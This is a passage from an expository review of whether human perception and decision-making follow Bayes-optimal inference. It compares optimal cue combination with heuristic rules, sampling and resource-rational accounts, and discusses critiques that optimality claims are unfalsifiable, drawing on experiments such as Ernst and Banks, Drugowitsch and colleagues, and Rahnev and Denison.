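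The best-cue rule does worst when the cues are equally reliable, because the observer gives up the whole benefit of the other cue. Plain averaging does worse as the cues become less equal, because the poor cue adds noise to the estimate. When r is √3, or 1.73, both rules give a standard deviation about 15% above the optimum. An observer who averaged the cues below that ratio and used only the better one above it would therefore never exceed the optimum by more than about 15%. This observer would need to know only whether one cue was much better than the other.

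Ruling out both the best-cue rule and plain averaging therefore requires at least two noise ratios. Ernst and Banks met this requirement in their experiment on sight and touch. The condition with 133% noise tested the best-cue rule, and the lowest and highest noise levels tested plain averaging, which would have given thresholds 30 to 39% above the optimum at those levels.

Even with a well-chosen noise ratio, an experiment needs enough data to distinguish optimal cue combination from the best-cue rule. Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, simulated hundreds of thousands of experiments on observers who combined cues optimally, and counted how often a standard statistical test distinguished their thresholds from the best-cue rule's predictions. With four observers, 150 trials per threshold and a noise ratio of 2, the test did so only about a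 quarter of the time. Published guidelines allow a ratio that large, and experiments in this field commonly use four observers.

Scarfe also examined a popular way of supporting the optimal model, which is to plot each person's result against the model's prediction and report how well a straight line fits. He simulated observers who used only their better cue and plotted their results against the optimal predictions. The fits were often as good as those in published papers that claimed optimal integration. With four observers, a good fit could hardly distinguish the two models. A straight line can fit well even if every prediction is too high or too low, so this analysis discards the optimal model's main advantage, that it predicts actual values.

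### Switching gives the right average and the wrong spread

As the example of the 52 mm block showed, an observer who uses each cue with a probability equal to its optimal weight gives the optimal average response but varies more. When the cues agree, the variance of a switching observer is the average of the two cues' variances, each multiplied by the probability of using that cue:

[r²/(1 + r²)] · 1 + [1/(1 + r²)] · r² = 2r²/(1 + r²)

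This is exactly twice the optimal variance, so the standard deviation is √2 times the optimum whatever the cues' relative noise. Unless the cues are equally reliable, switching is also worse than always using the better cue. In Ernst and Banks's experiment with a clean image, switching would have given a threshold of 0.051, compared with 0.04 for sight alone and a predicted optimum of 0.036. Scarfe's simulations indicate that four observers are usually enough to detect a difference of this size.

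Switching between prior and evidence also makes estimates less precise. In the earlier example with a prior standard deviation of 2 and a noise standard deviation of 1, the optimal estimate gives the measurement a weight of 0.8 and has a mean squared error of 0.8. Someone who reported the measurement on 80% of trials and the prior mean on the rest would show the same average bias towards the prior, but their mean squared error would be 1.6. Ignoring the prior would give an error of 1. Switching is therefore a serious alternative explanation for average responses, but it cannot explain near-optimal precision.

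A conflict between the cues makes switching easier to detect, because it adds p(1 − p)c² to the variance of a switching observer's responses, where p is the proportion of trials on which the observer follows one particular cue and c is the size of the conflict. With two equally reliable cues of standard deviation 1 and a conflict of 1.5, the switching observer's standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.25, while an optimal observer who still treats the cues as one source keeps a standard deviation of 0.71. The responses form two peaks only if the conflict is more than twice the cues' standard deviation. Conflicts that people do not notice are often smaller than that, so experimenters have to compare the whole distribution of responses with each rule's prediction rather than just look for two peaks.

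Two peaks in the estimates would not prove that observers use a simple rule either. *Fractional neural sampling as a theory of spatiotemporal probabilistic computations* describes a model in which neural activity moves among probable values in short steps with occasional long jumps. The model draws its estimates from a posterior, yet its estimates of motion direction have two peaks like those that other researchers had explained by switching.

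### Running averages, tables and outliers

A running average can replace a learned prior with little loss of accuracy. In the same example, suppose the observer sees the object's true position after each trial and moves the remembered value m a fraction a of the way towards it. Older trials count for less and less, and m varies around the true prior mean with a variance of 4a/(2 − a). If the observer gives m the optimal weight for the prior mean, 0.2, the mean squared error rises only from 0.80 to 0.83 when a is 0.3. Even when a is 1 and the observer remembers only the last position, the error is 0.96, which is still lower than if the observer ignored the past.

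An experimenter is therefore unlikely to notice from accuracy alone that someone has remembered only a few recent trials, but could look for responses that depend on the last few events. Rahnev and Denison report that such effects are ubiquitous in perceptual tasks, even when successive trials are unrelated. However, a running average supplies only the centre of the prior. The observer must get the weight of 0.2 in some other way, because it depends on the prior's width and on the noise.

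A learned table can supply the weight too. Suppose the observer divides the possible measurements into narrow ranges and stores, for each range, the average true position revealed by feedback. With enough trials, this average approaches the posterior mean, which is the optimal estimate under squared error, even though the observer never uses Bayes's rule. After n trials in a range, chance variation in the stored average adds a fraction 1/n to the mean squared error, so 20 trials bring the error within 5% of the optimum. *Optimal Estimation in Sensory Systems* (Simoncelli, 2009) describes three quite different methods of obtaining an optimal estimator, each suited to different available information.

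A table applies only to the conditions in which the observer learned it. A new prior or noise level requires new entries, and learning them takes feedback. Ernst and Banks gave their participants no feedback, so any table the participants used must have come from a lifetime of handling objects they could see.

Discounting outliers imitates causal inference. Suppose two cues each have a noise standard deviation of 1, but on a fifth of trials the second cue comes from something else and could fall anywhere in a range 20 units wide. An ideal observer, who weighs the probability of a common source on every trial, would have a mean squared error of about 0.68. Someone who averages the cues when they differ by less than 3.5 units, and otherwise uses only the first, would have an error of about 0.71. Always averaging gives an error of about 2.1, and always using the first cue gives 1. In this example,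 ignoring the second cue when it differs greatly from the first provides nearly all the benefit of causal inference, although the observer has to find a suitable limit.

Simple rules can match the optimum in choices as well. Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, showed people 2, 5 or 10 coloured balls and asked which of two jars they came from. In one block, the rare colour made up 20% of one jar and 10% of the other. An ideal observer adds up the evidence from every ball, with each rare ball counting about six times as much as a common one. For samples of 2 or 5 balls, this leads to the same choices as the simple rule of picking the 20% jar whenever a rare ball appears. The two differ only with 10 balls, where the ideal observer needs at least two rare balls to pick that jar. If the three sample sizes were equally frequent,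 the simple rule would be right on 61% of trials and the ideal observer on 63%.

Eissa and colleagues fitted several heuristic and Bayesian models to the choices of 198 people. Heuristics, including guessing, best described 45% of them in this block, but only 14% in an easier block where the proportions were 40% and 10%. Many of the people best described by a Bayesian model gave the rare balls the wrong weight, and their choices tended to be more biased but less variable than those of the heuristic users. Everyone could see the balls clearly, so the experiment concerns reasoning from evidence more than sensory noise. It still shows that people doing the same task can use different kinds of procedures.

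### Where a rule would get reliability from

Defenders of the Bayesian view can reply that the successful rules depend on reliability just as the optimal one does. An observer must know which cue is better in order to use it, and needs the same weights as for optimal averaging in order to switch between cues with the right probabilities. If reliability changes from trial to trial, as in Ernst and Banks's experiment, the observer must also keep track of it, so the heuristic account then includes a central part of the Bayesian one.

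Reliability can also depend on many things at once. When people judge a surface's slant, for example, the difference between the two eyes' images becomes less reliable as the surface moves further away, but the perspective of its texture does not (Landy, Banks and Knill, 2011). A table of weights would need entries for distance and everything else that affects either cue, so it would soon become very large.

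The reply works against rules with fixed weights, but a much weaker ability than computing a posterior would also explain the behavior it cites. An observer could trust sight less whenever there is a visible sign of poor reliability, such as blur, low contrast or widely scattered dots, without knowing the corresponding variance. The adjustment need not be accurate either. If someone misjudges the ratio of the two cues' reliabilities by a factor of two but otherwise averages correctly, the standard deviation of the combined estimate is at most about 6% above the optimum, whatever the true ratio, and most experiments would miss a difference that small.

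By Ma's definitions, an observer who responds to blur in this way performs a probabilistic computation. Reliability weighting is thus good evidence that observers use information about uncertainty, but it does not show whether they combine that information with a prior and a loss function according to Bayes's rule.

### The transfer test

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, consider near-optimal performance a necessary but weak criterion for a Bayesian procedure. They describe a method that combines cues nearly optimally but bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory. As a stronger criterion, they propose the transfer test described earlier. An observer who stores the prior, the likelihood and the loss function separately should adjust at once to a known change in any of them, without new feedback.

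In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) applied this test to noise. Participants guessed the horizontal position of a hidden octopus from a cloud of eight dots. The positions of white and black octopuses had different priors, with standard deviations of 1% and 2.5% of the screen's width. For three blocks, the dots had a standard deviation of 0.6% or 3%, and participants saw the true position after every guess. The researchers then added a new kind of cloud, with a standard deviation of 6%.

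For an observer limited only by the scatter of the dots, the optimal weight for the 3% cloud is 0.47 with the narrow prior and 0.85 with the wide one. The optimal weights for the new 6% cloud are 0.18 and 0.58. A Bayesian observer who had learned both priors would use these lower weights from the first trial. An observer relying on a learned table would have no entry for the 6% cloud. If they borrowed the entries for the most similar cloud, their weights would stay at 0.47 and 0.85 until feedback changed them.

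Experimenters must therefore look at the first trials after the change or, better, withhold feedback. Sato and Körding withheld feedback in 2014 and found immediate transfer, but Kiryakova and colleagues found it only when they told participants that the priors differed in width.

Experimenters can instead change the loss function. Maloney and Zhang describe an experiment in which people first practised reaching for a target in a specified time, then had to choose their own timing under new rewards and penalties. A rival rule is to adjust by trial and error, aiming further from the penalty after each penalty and a little closer after each miss on the other side. In simulations, this rule led to roughly the same final average times as people chose. But it also made successive reaches resemble each other and usually made timing more variable than during practice, and people's reaches showed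 neither pattern.

An observer could pass a transfer test without using Bayesian inference. Someone who had noticed that wider clouds deserve less trust could extend the trend to a new cloud. In the octopus task with the wide prior, extending the trend in a straight line gives a weight of 0.67, not far from the Bayesian 0.58. A change in the right direction is therefore weak evidence, and the size of the change matters. An observer who fails the test may still be using Bayes's rule, but with a prior that is wrong or only half learned. Maloney and Zhang suggest also estimating a person's prior for the same quantity in two different experiments. They see serious grounds to question the whole Bayesian approach if the two estimates disagree.

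Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, devised a version of the test in which the prior and loss function change but the best policy stays the same. In the two-choice task described earlier, for example, the optimal boundary is 0 when the priors and losses are equal, and also when a four-to-one loss cancels out a four-to-one prior. An observer who had stored only the boundary would have no reason to move it when the experimenter switched between these combinations. A Bayesian observer would have to learn the new prior and loss function, and might move the boundary for a while if one took longer to learn than the other. Using changes like this, Sohn and Jazayeri found support for Bayesian learning when people judged time intervals, but not when they adapted their reaches to a rotated view of their movements.

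## The view that inference is Bayesian but approximate

A person could follow the form of Bayes's rule and still perform much worse than the ideal observer. Their internal model of how measurements arise might be wrong. They might have the right model but make small random errors in weighing and adding up the evidence. Or they might base their answer on a few random samples from the posterior instead of the whole distribution. Researchers who take this view accept that people often perform suboptimally, and try to find out why. This is difficult mainly because quite different imperfections can produce almost the same behaviour.

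### A wrong internal model

Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argued in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that neuroscientists attribute too much of the variability in behaviour to noise in the nervous system, and that in complex tasks more of it comes from inference with a wrong or simplified model. Their example is a politician who gets weekly approval ratings from two polling companies. Company A asks 900 people and company B asks 100, so the best estimate gives A's figure a weight of 0.9. A politician who assumes that both companies ask the same number of people will take the plain average.

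If true approval is 60%, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points for A's figure and 4.9 for B's. It is 1.5 points for the optimal combination and 2.6 for the plain average. The wrong assumption accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variance in the politician's estimate, even though the politician's arithmetic adds no randomness. The effect is this large only because the politician misjudges the relative reliability of the polls by a factor of nine.

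The loss can be far greater when the internal model concerns a whole image. Beck and colleagues simulated a detector that judged whether a striped patch, with a little noise on every pixel, tilted 5° one way or the other. A detector designed for stripes half as wide gave responses with a standard deviation 54 times that of the optimal detector. They also simulated a network of neurons that combined sight and sound, in which adding neurons averaged out the noise of individual cells but did not reduce the loss from giving the poorer cue too much weight.

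These simulations show that a wrong model can matter more than noise, not that it usually does. Beck and colleagues have a good argument that some error is inevitable in complex tasks. Nobody has a complete model of how cars can look, and even with one, exact inference may take too long. The time it takes to work out which odours are in a mixture, for instance, grows exponentially with the number of possible odours. Beck and colleagues expect people to be close to optimal in simpler tasks, such as detecting a few photons in the dark.

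Their account also predicts that if the visual system analyses moving stripes more efficiently than moving dots, people should seem noisier with the dots, even when both displays carry the same information. If the noise came from inside the neurons, there would be no reason to expect this difference.

### Random errors in the inference

A fixed internal model, even a wrong one, always produces the same answer from the same measurements, whereas random errors in the calculation make the answer vary. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, used this difference to separate people's mistakes by cause.

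Participants saw a sequence of 2 to 16 striped patterns, or "cards", at about three per second, and then said which of two decks the cards came from. The tilts in one deck were centred on +45° from vertical and those in the other on −45°, but the tilts in each deck varied so much that a single card gave little evidence of its deck. A coloured ring around the cards showed throughout which tilts belonged to which deck. For a card with tilt θ, the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two decks is sin 2θ. A card at +45° is therefore 2.7 times as probable under one deck as under the other, and a vertical or horizontal card is equally probable under both. The ideal observer adds up these values and chooses according to the sign of the total.

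People were less accurate than this, and their choices could have gone wrong at any of three stages. The table gives the share of the excess variability that Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed to each stage in their first two experiments.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Effect of more cards | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory processing | The person misperceives the tilt of each card | Variability grows | 5.8% | 1.1% |
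| Inference | The person misjudges what each card implies, or adds it up wrongly | Variability grows | 88.7% | 96.1% |
| Response selection | A random error affects the final choice | No change | 5.5% | 3.2% |

Variability grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, which ruled out response selection as the main cause. Sensory noise could explain the variability only if people's threshold for telling tilts apart were 19° with two decks and 23° in a version with three, although the cards were of the same kind. The second experiment tested this explanation directly by using a tone on half the trials to signal that participants should judge only the last card, whose tilt was between 1° and 8° from the boundary between the decks. Their threshold on these trials was 2.4°, far below the 21° needed for sensory noise to explain their choices about whole sequences.

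In a third experiment, 18 people saw each sequence again later without being told. Any systematic bias, known or unknown, should make a person repeat the same choice, so the proportion of repeated choices indicates how much of the error is systematic. Biases accounted for 33% of the suboptimality with two decks and 37% with three. They included giving too much weight to the latest cards and to tilts near vertical or horizontal. The rest, about two-thirds, was random, and little of it came from sensory noise or response selection. With two decks, people lost 29% of the information in each card to the random part alone. Accuracy neither rose nor fell during the sessions, so lack of practice and fatigue are unlikely explanations.

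In this task, a fixed but mistaken model accounts for only about a third of the loss, less than Beck and colleagues' argument might suggest. But the task was simple, and people could see the correct model on the screen. The share may differ in other tasks. The Drugowitsch Lab (2020) later announced work in which variable behaviour could result from suboptimal assumptions rather than neuronal noise. Drugowitsch and colleagues also assumed that the calculation was Bayesian in form. All the models they compared added up evidence as the ideal observer does, but someone who had only learned how much each tilt should count could keep the same running total.

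People's models can also be wrong because they do not allow for their own random errors. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge the average tilt of several striped patterns. They propose that people allow for noise in their senses but not for the further noise that arises when they combine conflicting items.

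### Showing people the prior

Some apparent failures of inference may be failures of learning. In Körding and Wolpert's experiment with a two-peaked prior, an error in learning the prior would have looked like an error in using it. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, avoided this problem by displaying the prior on every trial.

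Participants saw 100 dots along a line and imagined them as children in a courtyard. The computer picked one child at random, who threw a ball straight ahead but not very accurately, and participants tried to encircle that child with a cursor. The ball landed either near the line or far from it, and long throws were less accurate. The dots (the prior) and the ball (the cue) stayed in view, so participants didn't have to remember them. All 24 participants trained with Gaussian priors of different widths. One group of eight then continued with Gaussian priors, another with other single-peaked priors, and the third with mostly two-peaked priors.

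Acerbi and colleagues measured performance as the probability of encircling the right child, divided by the ideal observer's probability. The averages were 0.89 for the Gaussian priors, 0.83 for the other single-peaked priors and 0.89 for the two-peaked priors. Two-peaked priors were no harder to use than Gaussian ones once people could see them, which suggests that people in earlier experiments had trouble learning them. But with eight people per group, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

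To find out why people still fell short, Acerbi and colleagues compared 24 Bayesian models with different combinations of imperfections. In the best one, the observer slightly misjudges the reliability of the ball, misreads the shape of the prior from the dots, has occasional lapses and makes random errors with the posterior. The random errors follow a simple rule:

probability of aiming at a position ∝ (posterior probability of that position)^κ

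If κ is very large, the observer always aims at the most probable position. If κ is 1, the observer chooses each position in proportion to its probability of being right, which is called probability matching. People were more consistent than probability matching predicts, and the comparison also rejected a strategy of averaging a few random draws from the posterior. But the experiment could not distinguish an observer with a noisy posterior from one who builds a rough posterior from random draws and then picks the best response to it, because the same rule describes both.

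### Searching for a target

Acerbi and colleagues compared only Bayesian models. Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, also tested ten heuristics. Thirty people looked at four ellipses and said whether one of them was a target. On average, targets tilted clockwise and distractors tilted anticlockwise. The ellipses appeared for 67 milliseconds or stayed until the person answered. In the brief displays, some ellipses were rounder than others, which made their tilt harder to see.

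For each of the four ellipses, the ideal observer divides the probability of the apparent tilt if the ellipse is a target by its probability if the ellipse is a distractor. It reports a target if the average of these ratios exceeds one. Less reliable ellipses give ratios closer to one, so they affect the decision less. People's sensitivity, which measures how well they distinguished displays with a target from those without, was on average 18.1% below the ideal observer's.

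In the brief displays, the best model was a Bayesian observer with random error added to the final quantity that determines the decision. It performed clearly better than the same observer without that error, observers that ignored differences in reliability, and all ten heuristics. With unlimited viewing time, a noisy version of one heuristic, reporting a target whenever the most clockwise tilt exceeds a limit, did about as well as the noisy Bayesian observer. All the ellipses were equally reliable in that condition, and the two procedures make nearly the same predictions there. The evidence for Bayesian inference therefore comes from the displays that mixed reliable and unreliable items.

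Stengård and van den Berg also estimated how much each kind of imperfection reduced performance. With unlimited viewing, faulty computation accounted for 93% of the loss and sensory noise for the rest. With brief displays, computation accounted for only 27%. Beck and colleagues' claim that inference matters more than noise therefore holds here with unlimited viewing but not with brief displays. Faulty computation covers several kinds of error, however. In simulations, a wrong belief about how much the tilts varied, a misjudgement of one's own sensory noise, and random mistakes all had nearly the same effect on decisions.

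Not every search task favours the imperfect Bayesian observer. Zhang and Geisler (2025), in *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, found that people searching brief displays did slightly better than a Bayesian observer who treats information from each location as independent. Simple, fixed heuristics came close to the optimum in their task.

### Deciding from a few draws

Statisticians who cannot calculate a posterior exactly often approximate it by sampling. They draw values at random, with more probable values turning up more often, and base their conclusions on hundreds or thousands of draws. People often behave as if they had taken only one or two draws. In *One and Done*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) showed that taking so few can be the best policy if draws take time.

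Suppose that the better of two answers has a posterior probability p. The ideal observer always gives that answer and is right with probability p. Someone who takes k draws and follows the majority gives it with some lower probability q, and is right with probability

q·p + (1 − q)·(1 − p)

With a single draw, q equals p. When p is 0.7, one draw gives 58% correct answers, compared with 70% for the ideal observer. When p is 0.95, it gives 90.5% instead of 95%. If all values of p between 0.5 and 1 are equally common, the ideal observer is right 75% of the time. The table shows how close a few draws come to that accuracy, and how many correct answers a person would give in the time needed for 100 pure guesses.

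| Draws per decision | Accuracy | Correct answers if a draw takes 1/10 as long as responding | Correct answers if a draw takes 1/100 as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 60.6 | 66.0 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 53.8 | 68.0 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 47.6 | 68.0 |
| 11 | 73.1% | 34.8 | 65.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first draw, and further draws soon add too little to justify the time they take. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, Vul and colleagues find that one draw is best as long as responding takes less than about ten times as long as a draw. They assume that another decision is always waiting, so saved time has value. Their argument does not apply to someone with one important choice and plenty of time to make it.

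Some of the evidence for sampling comes from a study in which people predicted everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that had been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to optimal, but individual answers were spread out much like the posterior. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei pointed out in 2008 that a group can produce optimal averages even if each member knows only a few examples, and they called a two-sample account "qualitatively distinct" from a Bayesian one. Vul and colleagues reply that taking few samples may be a sensible way to approximate Bayesian inference. Their account also predicts that people take more samples when more is at stake. Across 25 earlier experiments on probability matching, the estimated number of samples rose with the stakes (a correlation of 0.61), although the experiments also differed in many other ways.

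Sampling leads to characteristic errors. If a possibility has a 10% probability, a person who takes five draws will miss it 59% of the time. Estimates also become more variable. Averaging k draws from a Gaussian posterior, instead of using its exact mean, raises the mean squared error by a fraction 1/k. In the earlier example of estimating a position, a single draw would double this error from 0.8 to 1.6.

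Cue-combination experiments would not reveal this extra variability. If people take the same number of draws whether they use one sense or two, all their thresholds rise by the same factor, and the single-sense thresholds still predict the combined one. Ernst and Banks's results therefore fit one draw per judgement as well as they fit exact inference.

*Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (Sanborn and Chater, 2016) uses sampling to explain why people who seem to perceive and move in a Bayesian way do badly on simple questions about probability. In this account, the brain draws samples without representing or calculating probabilities, and it would obey probability theory only if it could draw infinitely many. (Whether neural activity itself consists of such samples is a separate question.) *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain* (Chater, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea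 to biases such as anchoring, in which a judgement stays too close to a number the person has just considered. A sampler that started from that number and moved only a short way with each draw would show this bias, because a few draws would not take it far.

### Counting the cost of computation

Vul and colleagues' calculation is an example of resource-rational analysis, which looks for the best policy after weighing the benefits of computation against the resources it uses. Pitkow (2024) applied the same reasoning to the control of movement and other systems, and found that an agent can benefit overall by giving up some task performance to use fewer resources on inference.

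The cost need not be time. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* considers an observer who pays for precise beliefs. If λ is the price of precision, the best belief is

belief ∝ (prior × likelihood)^(1/(1 + λ))

When λ is zero, this is Bayes's rule. When λ is 0.25, the exponent is 0.8, and a Gaussian belief keeps the same mean but has a 25% larger variance. The effect builds up over a series of observations, because each belief becomes the prior for the next. The latest observation gets 0.8 of its full weight, the one before it 0.64 and the one before that 0.51. However long the series, the total weight never exceeds that of four full observations. Such an observer relies too much on recent events, as people often do.

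A critic could object that researchers are free to choose the cost after seeing the errors. In *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (2021), a cost on precision makes estimated probabilities less extreme than the true ones, so the observer overestimates the probability of rare events, while a cost on unpredictability makes the observer underestimate it. A researcher could therefore call either mistake rational by choosing the cost that predicts it. Relying on recent events also has more than one rational explanation, since it would be the right policy for someone who believes that the world keeps changing.

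The same problem arises if the internal model can be anything. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, suggest that addiction may be optimal inference from unusual prior beliefs, and say that suboptimal behaviour in general is not evidence against Bayes-optimal accounts. But if a researcher infers the beliefs only from the behaviour they are meant to explain, calling the behaviour optimal adds nothing to the description. This objection is part of a wider charge that Bayesian theories are unfalsifiable.

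Defenders can reply that a constraint does explain something if researchers measure it separately or use it to predict behaviour in a new task. By this standard, the evidence on sensory noise is good. If Drugowitsch and colleagues had not tested single cards, they could have fitted a threshold of 21° and attributed nearly all the errors to sensory noise. Stengård and van den Berg also measured sensory noise in a separate task, and used the results to constrain their Bayesian models. But their estimates of sensory noise still rose in the condition with the most variable tilts, where the ellipses were hardly any different. Those estimates probably included some errors caused by faulty inference, in which case people were further from optimal in that condition than the fitted model suggests.

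The evidence on noise in the inference itself is weaker, because both teams estimated it from the same choices it was meant to explain. Drugowitsch and colleagues found that the noise was a stable trait within their task, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two halves of the experiment. They also proposed a test of its source. Showing the cards faster should make choices less variable if people's memory of the running total decays randomly over time, but more variable if people can process only so many cards per second.

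Costs of computation are even harder to identify. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* does not fit its models to human data, and notes that most experiments on how people infer probabilities have used two equally likely outcomes. To distinguish a cost on precision from a cost on unpredictability, researchers would need to vary how often each outcome occurs and measure the direction of errors in people's estimates.

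## The view that claims of optimality explain little

If researchers can choose how heavily to penalise computation after seeing people's errors, they can call almost any error rational. Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in 2011 that Bayesian modellers have the same freedom with priors, likelihoods and loss functions. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, by Bowers and Davis, developed the argument a year later. The title refers to Rudyard Kipling's children's tales, in one of which the elephant has a trunk because a crocodile stretched its nose. Such a story explains a known fact, but a similar story could have explained the opposite just as well.

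Bowers and Davis defend an older view, in which perception relies on a "bag of tricks" and evolution produces solutions that are good enough rather than the best possible. They do not dispute that Bayes's rule is sound statistics or that people perceive and act well. Tricks that work well lead to nearly the same behaviour as optimal inference, so good performance alone cannot show which view is right.

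### Choosing the assumptions afterwards

Bowers and Davis use a medical example to show how much a prior matters. A blood test detects 99.5% of lung cancers and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. If 0.5% of 30-year-old men have the disease, one who tests positive has a 33% chance of having it. For a 90-year-old lifelong smoker with a prior probability of one in three, the same result means a 98% chance. Nobody can look up the visual system's prior the way a doctor can look up these base rates, and a modeller who is free to pick that prior can get very different answers from the same evidence.

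The two-choice task described earlier, in which +1 appears on 80% of trials, illustrates this freedom. An observer who puts the boundary at −0.35 instead of −0.69 seems to use the prior too little, but −0.35 is the best boundary for someone who believes that +1 appears on two-thirds of trials, or who knows the true frequency but considers wrongly answering +1 twice as bad as wrongly answering −1. Any other boundary has similar explanations. Rahnev and Denison connect this problem with the complete class theorem from statistics. Roughly, any decision rule is optimal under some prior, unless another rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some.

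When part of an image disappears, people often see an illusory surface covering it, which a Bayesian can explain as the most probable cause of the disappearance. However, in moving displays studied by Barton Anderson and colleagues in 2011, people saw an illusory surface even though a clearly visible one already accounted for the disappearance. Anderson's group took this as evidence against Bayesian accounts, but another researcher replied that a broader Bayesian model could still explain it. Hilary Barth and two colleagues describe this exchange in a commentary on Rahnev and Denison's article, and conclude that the general claim that perception is Bayesian inference is untestable.

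Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that the critics confuse a framework with the models built in it. A particular Bayesian model can fail like any other hypothesis, but no single observation could refute the framework, just as none could refute the germ theory of disease or the theory of natural selection. Scientists judge a framework by whether its models predict new findings or need constant patching.

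The two-choice task supports this reply, as long as the experimenter tests more than one condition. If the observer with the boundary at −0.35 really believes that +1 appears on two-thirds of trials, their boundary should move to −1.39 when the noise doubles. If it stays at −0.35, a modeller can still call the observer optimal, but only by assuming that their belief in +1 fell to 54% because the image became noisier. That would be the kind of ad hoc adjustment Griffiths and colleagues have in mind. The critics' objection is therefore strong against a model fitted to one condition, and weaker against one that has to predict several with the same prior. It hardly applies to Ernst and Banks's experiment on sight and touch, because they measured the noise in each sense separately and had no parameters left to adjust.

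Griffiths and colleagues add that rival frameworks are at least as flexible. Someone who builds a neural network model chooses its architecture, learning rule and training examples, and these choices often receive less scrutiny than a prior. For example, people recognize common words faster than rare ones, and the advantage depends on the logarithm of a word's frequency. Many network models include a logarithm simply because it fits the data. In a Bayesian model of reading by Dennis Norris, who co-wrote the reply, the effect follows from using word frequencies as the prior, and these can be measured independently of the behaviour the model explains. But the flexibility of other models does not make a poorly constrained Bayesian model more convincing.

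### Untested rivals and missing mechanisms

Bowers and Davis also complain that Bayesian researchers seldom compare their models with non-Bayesian ones. Griffiths and colleagues answer that such comparisons are "extremely common", and cite a study of visual search that tested a Bayesian model against seven alternatives. The complaint is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2012. Shen and Ma have since compared the optimal rule in a perceptual task with 24 other rules, and Stengård and van den Berg included ten heuristics in their comparison. The complaint still applies to many experiments on cue combination. Scarfe's simulations showed that these experiments often have too few participants to rule out the best-cue rule.

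Griffiths and colleagues also argue that it makes little sense to compare some explanations as if they were rivals. A physicist can explain a bird's flight by aerodynamics and a biologist by muscles and bones, and both can be right. Most Bayesian models resemble the physicist's explanation, because they describe the problem that people solve and its best solution, but not the mental processes they use to solve it.

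Critics object that Bayesian models leave out the mental processes that produce behaviour. Jones and Love compared such models to behaviourism, the attempt to explain behaviour without referring to anything inside the head. In their view, Bayes's rule is almost trivial, and the interesting psychology lies in which hypotheses a person considers and how they search through them. Bowers and Davis similarly argue that many important constraints on the mind come from biology, evolution and the way the brain processes information, and that researchers cannot discover these constraints by asking what the mind ought to do.

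Griffiths and colleagues accept much of this. They say that exact optimal computation is not a viable hypothesis about the brain in complex tasks such as recognizing odours, and they expect people to use approximations, which need not look Bayesian. In one such approximation, a person only remembers past events and compares them with the present one, recalling more strongly those that resemble it more. The stored memories serve as the prior and the resemblance as the likelihood.

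Griffiths and colleagues also say that Bayesian modellers compare behaviour with the optimal solution to explain why people act as they do, and rarely aim to show that people are optimal. In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) object that in practice researchers also take a model's success as evidence of optimality. They have a point, since Alexandre Pouget, who co-wrote the reply, had made that inference himself in his 2004 article with Knill and had gone on to draw conclusions about neurons. If Griffiths and colleagues are right about what most Bayesian modellers claim, a good fit to behaviour gives little direct support to the idea that the brain's procedure uses Bayes's rule, and still less to any claim about neurons.

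### Suboptimal decisions in every kind of task

To find out how often claims of optimality are false, Rahnev and Denison reviewed eight classes of perceptual task and found reports of suboptimal behaviour in all of them. In choices between two stimuli, people favour one answer without good reason. They also shift their boundary between the two answers in response to previous trials or irrelevant rewards. When one stimulus becomes more common or more valuable, they usually adjust the boundary too little. When they have to balance speed against accuracy, they mostly take too long. They tend to be overconfident in hard tasks and underconfident in easy ones. Their performance in one task often fails to match their performance in a related one. For example, seeing both stimuli instead of one should improve sensitivity by a factor of √2, but often improves it less. They sometimes give cues the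 wrong weights, or gain nothing from a second cue. The last class covers illusions and other biases, such as when a vertical line seems to lean after someone has stared at a tilted one.

Rahnev and Denison's own re-analysis concerns the first class. Studies of choices between two similar stimuli, such as leftward and rightward motion, typically find that the group's average boundary is close to the optimum. But in the grating experiment described earlier, they found a significant bias in 57 of the 68 individual sessions, when chance alone would have produced about three. People who favoured one answer on one day also tended to favour it on the others. In another experiment, 12 of 21 people had a significant bias even though they did not learn which button meant which direction until after the stimulus. A preference for one hand or button therefore cannot explain all such biases.

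With 480 trials per session, a bias becomes statistically significant when someone gives one answer on about 55% of trials. A bias of that size lowers accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points for an observer who could otherwise get 84% right. The number of significant sessions is therefore evidence that bias is common, but not that it reduces accuracy much.

In a commentary, Patrick Simen and Fuat Balcı objected on similar grounds when Rahnev and Denison cited their research as evidence of suboptimality. They point out that participants who had to balance speed against accuracy earned 97 to 99% of the greatest possible reward, which they call suboptimal only "in the sense that 3.14 does not equal pi". But they also say that people failed badly when the quality of the evidence changed between conditions.

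The review also cannot show how common suboptimal behaviour is, because Rahnev and Denison deliberately collected examples of it. They refute the claim that perceptual decisions are optimal in general, but it is unclear how many researchers still make it. In another commentary, Claire Chambers and Konrad Körding counted 185 articles that used Bayesian models of human behaviour. About 30% claimed that people were optimal or nearly so, and 25% that they were suboptimal.

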